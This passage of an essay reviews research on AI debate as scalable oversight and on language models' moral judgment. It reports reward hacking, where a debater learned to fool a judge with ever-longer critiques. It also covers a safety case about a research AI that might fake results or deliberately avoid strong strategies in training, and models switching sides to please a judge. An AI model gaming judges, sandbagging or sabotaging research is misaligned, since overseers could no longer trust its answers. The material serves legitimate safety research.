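The fourth experiment measured conduct. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

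These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

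The results support Haidt's view in some ways and challenge it in others. People were more persuaded when they heard more claims, and conversations built on stories, values or sympathetic listening did no better than those built on facts. This suggests that information matters, not only warmth or rapport. But inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up. This is a bad sign for human judges in AI debate, although those judges also hear from an opponent with a reason to expose false claims.

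Most of this evidence concerns policy opinions, and all of it comes from strangers typing to each other. The participants volunteered for paid online studies and risked at most a pound. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a friend, a doctor or a speaker in the same room might do better than their canvassers.

### From months to decades

Each of these experiments intervened on a limited number of people without changing the society around them, which can make an argument look weaker than it is. If footbinding was a convention, a trial that persuaded one family in each village would have found no change in conduct, even though the same argument might have ended the custom if everyone had heard it. A trial can also make an intervention look stronger than it would be at scale. For instance, a student might eat less meat in November partly because the class made it interesting.

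The fading effects are also hard to interpret. The students at Occidental went back to their old habits after one lesson, whereas British abolitionists repeated their case for decades. Nobody has tested whether repetition on that scale would make an effect last. Hackenburg and colleagues say this is an open question for AI conversations, which people may have many times a week.

The people in these studies also risked less than the planters and army officers, who stood to lose a fortune or a career. Students gave up some ham and chicken, and donors gave up part of a pound. The Saudi husbands perhaps risked more than either, since the neighbors would eventually see their wives going out to work.

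None of the researchers compared the effect of a moral argument with the effect of news about other people's opinions on the same practice. A 7-point fall in meat purchases can't be directly compared with a 9-point rise in sign-ups for a job service, so these studies don't show whether argument or news of others' opinions is the stronger cause. A better test would give some villages or colleges an argument, others a report of their neighbors' views, and others both, and follow them all for ten years. Even that experiment would leave out the wars, elections and railroads that historians must consider when explaining how slavery and footbinding ended.

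## How AI debate turns arguments into a training signal

Hackenburg and colleagues found that people can barely tell which persuaders are making things up. This is a problem for AI developers, who commonly train a system by having a person, or an AI model standing in for one, score its answers, and then adjusting the system to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. If the scorer mistakes convincing answers for correct ones, the system learns to be convincing, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

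Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how a person can supervise them. People can label photographs themselves, so a system can learn by imitating them. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For some tasks, such as writing a proof thousands of pages long, neither approach works because nobody has the time or skill to check the result. Methods for supervising such tasks are called scalable oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) divides them into ways of training systems to be honest and ways of catching a finished system's errors. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way of training systems.

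### From a question to an update

Papers on debate usually call the two debaters Alice and Bob. A training run repeats these steps many times:

1. The developers put a question to Alice and Bob, who are usually two copies of the same AI system.
2. Each debater gives an answer. Researchers often assign opposite answers, though in the original proposal the debaters choose their own and may even agree.
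3. The debaters take turns making short statements that support their own answer or expose a flaw in the other's.
4. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The decision sets the reward. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so neither profits by going easy on its opponent.
6. The training algorithm changes the system's internal settings so that the statements that earned a high reward become more likely.

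After training, users can ask the system a question and stop at the second step, in the hope that it will give the answer it could best defend.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a lopsided form of debate for mathematics problems, in which Alice wrote a solution and Bob criticized it. The judge model then voted eight times, and each debater's share of the votes became its reward. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Alice's reward depended on convincing the judge, because neither the judge nor the training algorithm saw the correct answer.

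### Narrowing a false claim

Debate is useful if the debater who is right usually wins. Irving and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a debate about counting prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes from 1 to 100. There are 25, but the judge doesn't know that and doesn't want to count them. Bob says the claim is false. Alice must then split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left.

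| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and awards the debate to Bob. Alice could not have won by splitting the range differently, because her two counts have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. The judge only had to do some additions and one division. Counting the primes up to a million this way would take about twenty splits.

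### What the theory of 2018 proved

The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true and the debaters are about equally good, a debater who plays well gains nothing from a false answer because its opponent will expose it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a given setting. They also describe how training might fail even where it holds. For example, both debaters might become honest and get out of practice at spotting lies, so one could start lying again and win for a while.

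"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem about an idealized case in which a computer program limited to quick calculations replaces the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. On its own, this judge can settle only the questions that it can answer quickly. If one debater can show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. If the debaters can take turns attacking and defending the solution, then with perfect play the judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe.

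One such question is who would win a long board game if both sides played perfectly. Someone who could never work this out can watch two perfect players, check that they follow the rules, and see who wins.

Later theorists also considered how much work the judge must do. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge needs to inspect very few steps of a debate to settle any question that debate can settle. Doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of steps to inspect.

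Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy, and they ran only a small experiment alongside it. An image classifier, acting as judge, had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any.

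### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew at every step which half was wrong. Suppose Alice has instead written a program with 100 parts and claims it works. Both debaters know from its results that one part is faulty, but neither can tell which. If Bob has to point to the faulty part, he will probably choose the wrong one and lose, even though he is right that the program doesn't work.

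A dishonest debater can turn an easy question into many hard ones and hide an error among them. The researcher Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

One solution is to stop debaters from zooming in. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side with the correct answer has a better chance of winning even when its computing power is limited. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For example, a programmer would have to document every part of a program well enough to answer any plausible objection in advance, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

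Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still zoom in on smaller claims but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins. For the program, Bob can give each part a 99 percent chance of working. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, because she doesn't know where the fault is either.

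The protocol also rejects some true claims. Even if all 100 parts worked, Bob could say 99 percent for each, and a judge would struggle to tell that from 100, so the true claim would look the same as the false one. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that would survive small doubts about its parts, such as a set of overlapping tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. They think it is reasonable to require it, because human judgment is too imprecise for arguments that fail at the slightest error. Defining stability correctly was difficult, and three of them had to repair a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

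Those three and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either dispute one of them or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim counts as established if most of the 99 papers on it support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is not established, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find one. He can instead object that her argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

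With the earlier protocol, honesty wins on average, and Bob's winning strategy can depend on what Alice does. Li and colleagues prove that in their protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does. It can still take many debates to catch a lie, because the chance of finding it shrinks at each level. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, Bob finds the false claim in only one of 64 attempts on average.

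They also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using the judge's verdicts but no information about how the judge reached them. All of the theory so far treats judgment this way. It shows how to reduce a dispute to something small enough for a person to judge, and it assumes that the person judges it correctly.

### How good the judges are

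Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers to their mathematics problems but used them only to measure what training had done. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a system trained directly on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also held up afterward with debate, which matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

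This result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate because the judge favored long ones. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. Human judges may have a similar weakness, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's views shifted more when they heard more claims.

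A critic also doesn't help every judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge checked less once a critic was involved, and debate made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a judge gains little from a critic that knows no more than the judge.

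The most useful study of human judges so far is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers recorded what each judge believed before the debate, because a judge who gets the right answer afterward may have already known it. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 human participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which could be wrong.

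The table gives the share of judges' answers that were correct. The AI judges in it started with whatever they already believed.

| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One-sided advice | 84.4% | 76.6% |
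| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people who read a debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but they were still wrong about 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

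The results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent after a debate, though the drop could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. Discussion could also make AI judges worse. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer about twice as often as those who were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

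These figures may overstate how well debate works, because nobody had trained the debaters to win before these judges. A system that had learned over a long training run what the judges fall for might have misled them more often, as Bob did with his long critiques.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The case depends on four claims: debate training can teach the system to play the game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, continued training will keep the answers mostly correct while the system is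 in use, and a few errors would not cause a disaster.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- The system does not deliberately avoid strong strategies during training in order to keep the training from reinforcing them.
- Debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments.
- Human judges, or AI models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them.
- The arguments are stable. Without this, the protocol would stay safe but would often return no answer.
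- The system works in a setting where it would take many bad actions to do serious harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this case convincingly with current techniques. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts, even though they exclude questions that involve value judgments. They worry mainly about systematic errors, such as a shared bias, because they expect a judge's random errors to average out during training.

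Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a reason to worry about occasional errors too. They note that training may never find an honest winning strategy even if one exists, and they model debaters who have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone. When a learner sees the answers directly, ten wrong answers cause roughly ten extra mistakes. In some debates they construct, ten wrong verdicts cause many times that number. These are worst cases, and real training may be less sensitive to errors, but they show that we can't assume a good judge's few errors will stay few in the system it trains.

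Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't rule out deception either, because a debater can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to present and how to frame them.

### When the last claim is a moral one

All of these methods need the debate to end in a question the judge answers correctly, such as whether 7 divides 91 or whether a paper supports a claim. Suppose the debate is about whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat. Alice says it is, because the animals suffer. If Bob denies that they suffer, the debate can narrow to how much space a hen has, which the judge can look up. But Bob can accept all the facts and reply that a hen's suffering is not a good enough reason to give up chicken. The debaters can narrow this further, perhaps to whether pain matters less when the animal isn't human, but at some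 point the judge has to rely on her own moral beliefs. If those beliefs wrongly favor Bob, he wins, and the update makes the system better at defending the mistake.

Moral questions are also harder to split into parts. Alice's counts of primes had to add up to her total, but there is no agreed way to add up a hen's suffering, the price of food and the pleasure of eating it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not reach the right outcome when considerations don't combine in a simple way.

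Researchers would also struggle to notice when a judge got a moral question wrong, because they would have no ground truth to check the answer against. Kenton and colleagues could see that Alice was fooling their judge because they had an answer key, and Carro and colleagues could mark their judges' answers because the history of supersonic aircraft is documented. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well in experiments might work only where ground truth is available.

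Researchers can compare a judge's moral verdicts with those of philosophers or the public, but they might share the judge's mistake, as most learned Europeans in 1700 would have shared a judge's acceptance of slavery. Researchers can also test whether the verdicts are consistent, as some experiments on moral dilemmas do, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing questions on which people have a known bias and testing whether longer debates reduce it. This is worth doing, but it can reveal only biases that somebody has already recognized.

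## Tests of moral argument in language models

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers measure properties of a model's verdicts other than correctness. Suppose a man asks a model whether he was wrong to skip his brother's wedding. To measure agreement, researchers can compare the model's verdict with a reference answer they already trust. To measure consistency, they can reorder the possible answers and see whether the verdict changes. To measure resistance to pressure, they can have the man insist that he did nothing wrong and see whether the model changes its verdict to agree with him.

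When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for arguing well about ethics, it did better on one of these and worse on another.

### A tournament of arguments

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model found 185 conflicts between two duties in the novels and translated each into logical statements. A program then checked that a person could fulfill either duty but not both. This removed dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156.

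They trained a small version of Gemma-4, one of Google's open models. For each dilemma, they assigned it one of five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory), and it wrote eight answers arguing from that framework. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers. For each pair, it considered 15 qualities of a good argument, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections, and then chose the better answer overall.

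The order of the arguments often affects a judge model's choice, so this judge received each pair in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

From the wins and ties, the researchers estimated a strength *s* for each answer. The chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

where ν is a number above 1 that leaves room for ties. If ν is 2 and the answers are equally strong, each wins a third of the time and they tie the rest. The reward is an answer's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the other seven. Suppose an answer has a strength of 1 and is one standard deviation longer than average. The penalty is 0.3, so its reward is 0.7. If the other seven average −0.1, it did 0.8 better than they did, and training makes answers like it more likely.

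This process doesn't specify which duty should take priority. All eight answers argued from the same framework, so the reward never compared a Kantian argument with a utilitarian one. The reward favored well-argued answers, and the researchers hoped this would lead to better verdicts.

The judge was fairly good at recognizing a well-made case. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments written and rated by people, showing it each pair in both orders. It had no stable preference on a third of the pairs. On the rest, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 percent of the time, and 93.3 percent of the time where people's preference was strongest.

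### Firmer verdicts

The researchers then tested the model on questions it had not trained on.

| Test | What it measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | Consistency | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with whichever person tells the story | Resistance to pressure | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing | Resistance to pressure | 5.2% | 7.5% |
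| Model picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | Agreement with a reference answer | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Only consistency improved. The drop in siding with the narrator is too small to mean much, but the drop in accuracy on fables is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for framing are less reliable because the model graded its own replies. A larger Gemma model rated 54.3 percent of the pre-training replies as accepting the user's framing, ten times the share in the model's own grading. The larger model's grades also showed an increase of 4.3 points after training, so the increase is probably real, but we don't know how often the model accepts the user's framing.

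The model's prose also changed during training. An early answer explained that a person has dignity because he is a rational being, while a later answer to the same dilemma stated what we must set aside and what we must consider. Across the five frameworks, "must" and "should" became 24 to 49 percent more common, and the reward favored these words more than any other feature the researchers measured. Words that give reasons or concede a point, such as "because" and "though," became rarer. Part of the rise in "must" and "should" came from longer answers. "Can" and "may" also became more common under most frameworks, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the new style decisive but not dogmatic.

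The model seems to have learned how a confident moral argument sounds. It didn't adopt a particular ethical theory, and it came to use less Kantian vocabulary even when arguing as a Kantian.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest a reason this might make a model easier to lead. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest to find are those the user has just supplied. If the man who skipped the wedding says that his brother has always treated him badly, the model can reason firmly from that claim without checking whether it is true.

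They also tried the much less demanding method of putting four worked examples in front of the untrained model, and the results give some support to this explanation. With examples chosen for the purpose, the model's verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1 percent of the time, and it sided with the narrator 26.8 percent of the time, which was far better than training achieved. But it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of replies. Even four examples picked at random cut order effects to 4.3 percent, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4 percent. Making a model commit to something is evidently an easy way to make it consistent.

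The gain in consistency didn't extend to judging either. The trained model failed to reach a stable preference on 47.3 percent of the human-written pairs, up from 33.5 percent before training.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers trained one small model, which judged itself, and they trained each version only once. They can't say whether a separate judge would have produced the same style. They also trained two variants, one on invented dilemmas and one in which the reward also shaped the model's private reasoning. Both gained about as much consistency as the main version and sided with the narrator more often than it did.

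The fable test is a weak measure of moral judgment because a model could identify a fable's lesson without knowing whether the lesson is good. A 3-point drop means that training damaged something, perhaps only the model's ability to understand stories.

The tournament also had no rebuttals. In AI debate, an opponent gains by attacking a false premise, whereas here the judge never heard anyone challenge an argument. The result is evidence against rewarding good arguments as such, but it leaves open whether an opponent would have helped.

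### Models that discuss a dilemma

Several researchers have had models discuss moral questions with one another, but in most of these experiments the models try to agree and nobody judges or rewards them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole," a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) discussed the posts in pairs, choosing among five verdicts, until they agreed or had finished four rounds. The researchers told the models to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

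In one format, both models answered at the same time and then read each other's replies. The table shows the share of all 1,000 posts on which each model abandoned its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

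GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 posts. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 posts and GPT-4.1 on six. From these results alone, one might conclude that GPT-4.1 had better arguments or firmer principles.

In the other format the models took turns, so the second to speak had already read the first one's verdict. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 spoke second, and about 40 percent of the time when it spoke first. GPT-4.1 had been the model most resistant to changing its verdict in the first format, but in this one it was the most influenced by the verdicts before it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that seeing a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same one by about 9. For Gemini the figure was about 5, and for Claude there was almost no effect.

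Gemini's verdicts changed before it had read another model's reply. It cleared the narrator and blamed the other person in about 27 percent of posts when judging alone, and in about 51 percent when given the instructions for a discussion.

These models are now old, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each discussion once. But the differences are large, and a verdict about who was right should not depend on which model spoke first.

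In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how one model changes another's answers. They tested three small open models, having three copies of the same model discuss 2,400 questions, 800 of them about values and moral judgment. For comparison, each copy also reconsidered its answers alone for the same number of rounds.

They interrupted models that had just read the other copies' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Of the answers that changed after discussion, 48 to 65 percent had already changed at this point, depending on the model. When models reconsidered alone, the figure was 13 to 35 percent. In many cases, then, the reasoning a model wrote after a discussion justified a decision it had already made, much as Haidt says of people.

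On the values questions, however, the reasoning in the other copies' messages had about twice as much influence as their bare answers. The same text also had more influence when Batra and colleagues labeled it as the model's own earlier answer, and when they described its author as having a good track record.

On questions with a reference answer, discussion made the copies more likely to agree on a wrong answer, by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone. Three voters are more useful than one only if they make different mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness, three copies are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) independent voters, or only 1.07 when ρ is 0.9. On questions where the copies had at first disagreed, Batra and colleagues found that after twelve rounds they were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters. A unanimous panel of this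 kind therefore provides little more evidence than a single model.

### Debating moral questions before a judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of AI debate on moral questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. From 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, they kept the 145 on which four models gave stable answers when the wording changed. They treated these answers as each model's beliefs. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model as judge.

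In some debates, a model read a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, then chose which side to argue. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when there was no description. A debater trained to win would have a stronger incentive to argue the side the judge prefers.

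The real judge had no such personality and was told to be objective. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On moral questions, though, this advantage helps only if the debaters' beliefs are right, because a debater that sincerely believed something false would have it too.

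When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' beliefs, it rated those that went against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant. So the arguments that won debates were not the ones that looked best on their own. This complicates any method that rewards argument quality directly, as the DeepMind tournament did.

When the debaters took turns, the judge also tended to favor the one who spoke second. It chose the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each took. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior opinion probably played a large part. That side may instead have usually had the better case, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without a reference answer.

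### The same story told differently

A judge's opinion can also depend on how someone tells the story. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made small changes to 2,939 posts from the same Reddit community and collected about 129,000 verdicts from four models.

Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as often as the models gave different verdicts on an unchanged post. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3 percent, and adding a sentence meant to win sympathy or invite blame altered 10.8 percent, not always in the expected direction. In one post, a man worried that he had been wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four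 models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

The instructions mattered even more. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving identical instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5 percent. With no instructions, the models mostly offered supportive advice, and the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent. Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more stable.

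Some of these changes in verdict are reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a sentence such as "They've done this kind of thing before" is new evidence about the other person, and a sensible judge might change its verdict after reading it. But the position of the instructions in the prompt is not evidence about who behaved badly.

### Which measure could show moral improvement

Suppose a dilemma has two options and one of them is right. A model whose verdict changes with their order is wrong in exactly one order. If training makes it consistent, it will be right in both orders or wrong in both. Halving the number of changed verdicts, as the DeepMind team did, could therefore raise the model's accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. Inconsistency is still a useful warning, because it shows that something other than the moral facts is affecting the verdict.

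Resistance to pressure is more informative, but a model that never changes its mind would score perfectly on that too. GPT-4.1 gave way to Gemini on six posts out of 1,000, which could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. The better tests apply pressure without giving a reason, for example by having each side of a quarrel tell the story in turn. A model that stops siding with whoever is speaking has lost a real bias, though it could still reach the wrong verdict. To test whether it also gives way to good arguments, somebody has to decide which arguments are good.

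Agreement with a reference answer is the one measure that could be direct evidence of moral improvement, but it is only as good as the reference. Researchers can use it with some confidence on contested factual questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19 and the climate, where the researchers could score verdicts as right or wrong. With debate, human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and AI judges imitating people with particular beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time.

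The best available reference answers for ethics are verdicts that hardly anyone now disputes. They are a good check for whether training has damaged a model's moral judgment, but they are much less useful for showing that a model can find a moral mistake its own society hasn't noticed.

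## What the three histories imply for supervision by argument

Whole societies lived with dueling, footbinding and slavery for centuries, so these practices are useful for asking how AI debate would handle a moral mistake that its judges share. Someone who accepts Appiah's account might expect debate to do badly, for roughly these reasons:

1. Moral progress in the three histories came mainly from changes in honor, not from better arguments.
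2. Supervision by argument rewards a system for arguments that win before a judge.
3. So it rewards something that did little to produce moral progress.
4. Therefore it rewards the wrong thing on moral questions.

This argument extrapolates from the histories, as do the imagined debates below, which have judges from the past. It isn't Appiah's, since he published *The Honor Code* eight years before Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate.

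### Why the argument fails

The claim that honor was the main cause of these changes goes beyond the evidence. Army rules helped end dueling, factory yarn helped end footbinding, and the case against the slave trade won mass support soon after campaigners put it to the public. The histories support the weaker claim that good arguments were seldom enough on their own.

That claim is about what changes people's behavior, whereas the reward in AI debate is supposed to favor the right verdict. Even if taxes and smoking bans did more than medical research to make people give up cigarettes, medical journals should still judge papers by their evidence, not by how many readers quit. The argument needs a further premise, that whatever gets people to abandon a practice also shows that the practice is wrong. The histories contradict this premise, because honor also got people to take up dueling and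 footbinding.

The premise about supervision is true, but debate rewards the argument that a particular judge prefers, which may not be the better one. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a model for arguments it judged to be good, its verdicts became more consistent but no more accurate. If Davis is right that hardly anyone before the eighteenth century thought slavery was wrong everywhere, a judge from that period would have brought the mistake into the debate. If Appiah is right that people had known the moral case all along, the same judge would already have been close to the correct answer. So Appiah's claim supports the use of debate, though it looks like an objection, while Davis and Anderson give developers more to worry about.

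### Three debates with judges from the past

Suppose two copies of an AI system debate each practice before 100 judges from the society that had it. Alice argues that the practice is wrong, and Bob argues that it is permissible. Both know only what well-informed people knew at the time. The judges vote in secret, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes.

If British peers had judged a debate on dueling in 1829, Alice could have argued against it with the old objections from law, religion and reason. Appiah told The Philosophers' Magazine that all of this was "absolutely clear" at the time, even to defenders of honor. If so, Alice would have won, but the verdict would have changed nobody's conduct. A peer could have voted for her and sent a challenge the same day, because his vote would have been secret and a refusal to fight would have been public.

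The result also depends on whether we ask about dueling in general or about a particular quarrel. If we ask the same peers whether Wellington was right to challenge Winchilsea, many might say yes, as George IV did. A developer who used answers about particular quarrels might therefore train a system to advise insulted gentlemen to fight, even though answers to the general question would train it to condemn dueling.

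**Chinese literati on footbinding, 1890.** Alice can cite the Confucian teaching against mutilating the body. Some judges may believe that binding promotes health and fertility, but debate is well suited to correcting such factual mistakes. Alice can narrow the dispute to ulcers and lost toes, which many judges could have checked at home. Bob's best reply is that a father who stops binding while other families continue may ruin his daughter's chance of a good marriage. The judges might then agree that the custom is cruel and still vote that a father does right to follow it.

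The anti-footbinding societies proposed a better answer, that families pledge to stop together. A debate limited to "bind" and "don't bind" would exclude that answer, so whoever writes the two answers has already made part of the moral decision. Irving and colleagues originally let the debaters choose their own answers, which would help here. I'm less certain of my guess at this verdict than of my guess about dueling, because nobody surveyed the literati in 1890.

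If members of Parliament had judged a debate on the slave trade in 1780, Bob could have admitted that captives died on the voyage and replied that the trade made Britain rich and that France would take it over if Britain stopped. The dispute would then have been about how much an African's life counts against British interests, and many of the judges were wrong about that, so Bob would probably have won. In 1783, Parliament did nothing about the first Quaker petition against the trade.

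Modern experiments give some support to this guess. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people who began with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of cases after a debate, compared with 22.9 percent after advice from one side. People who began as skeptics did about the same either way. Debate seems to have done more to keep people from abandoning right answers than to correct wrong ones.

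Still, some members might have been open to persuasion. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were initially less confident gained more from debate. A member who had never thought about the slave trade might therefore have learned more from Alice than one who owned a plantation. The Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but by then a mass petition campaign was also putting pressure on members.

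| Stage | Peers, dueling, 1829 | Literati, footbinding, 1890 | Members of Parliament, slave trade, 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Centuries old | Centuries old | Recent, in its universal form |
| Spread among the judges | Nearly complete | Probably wide | Slight |
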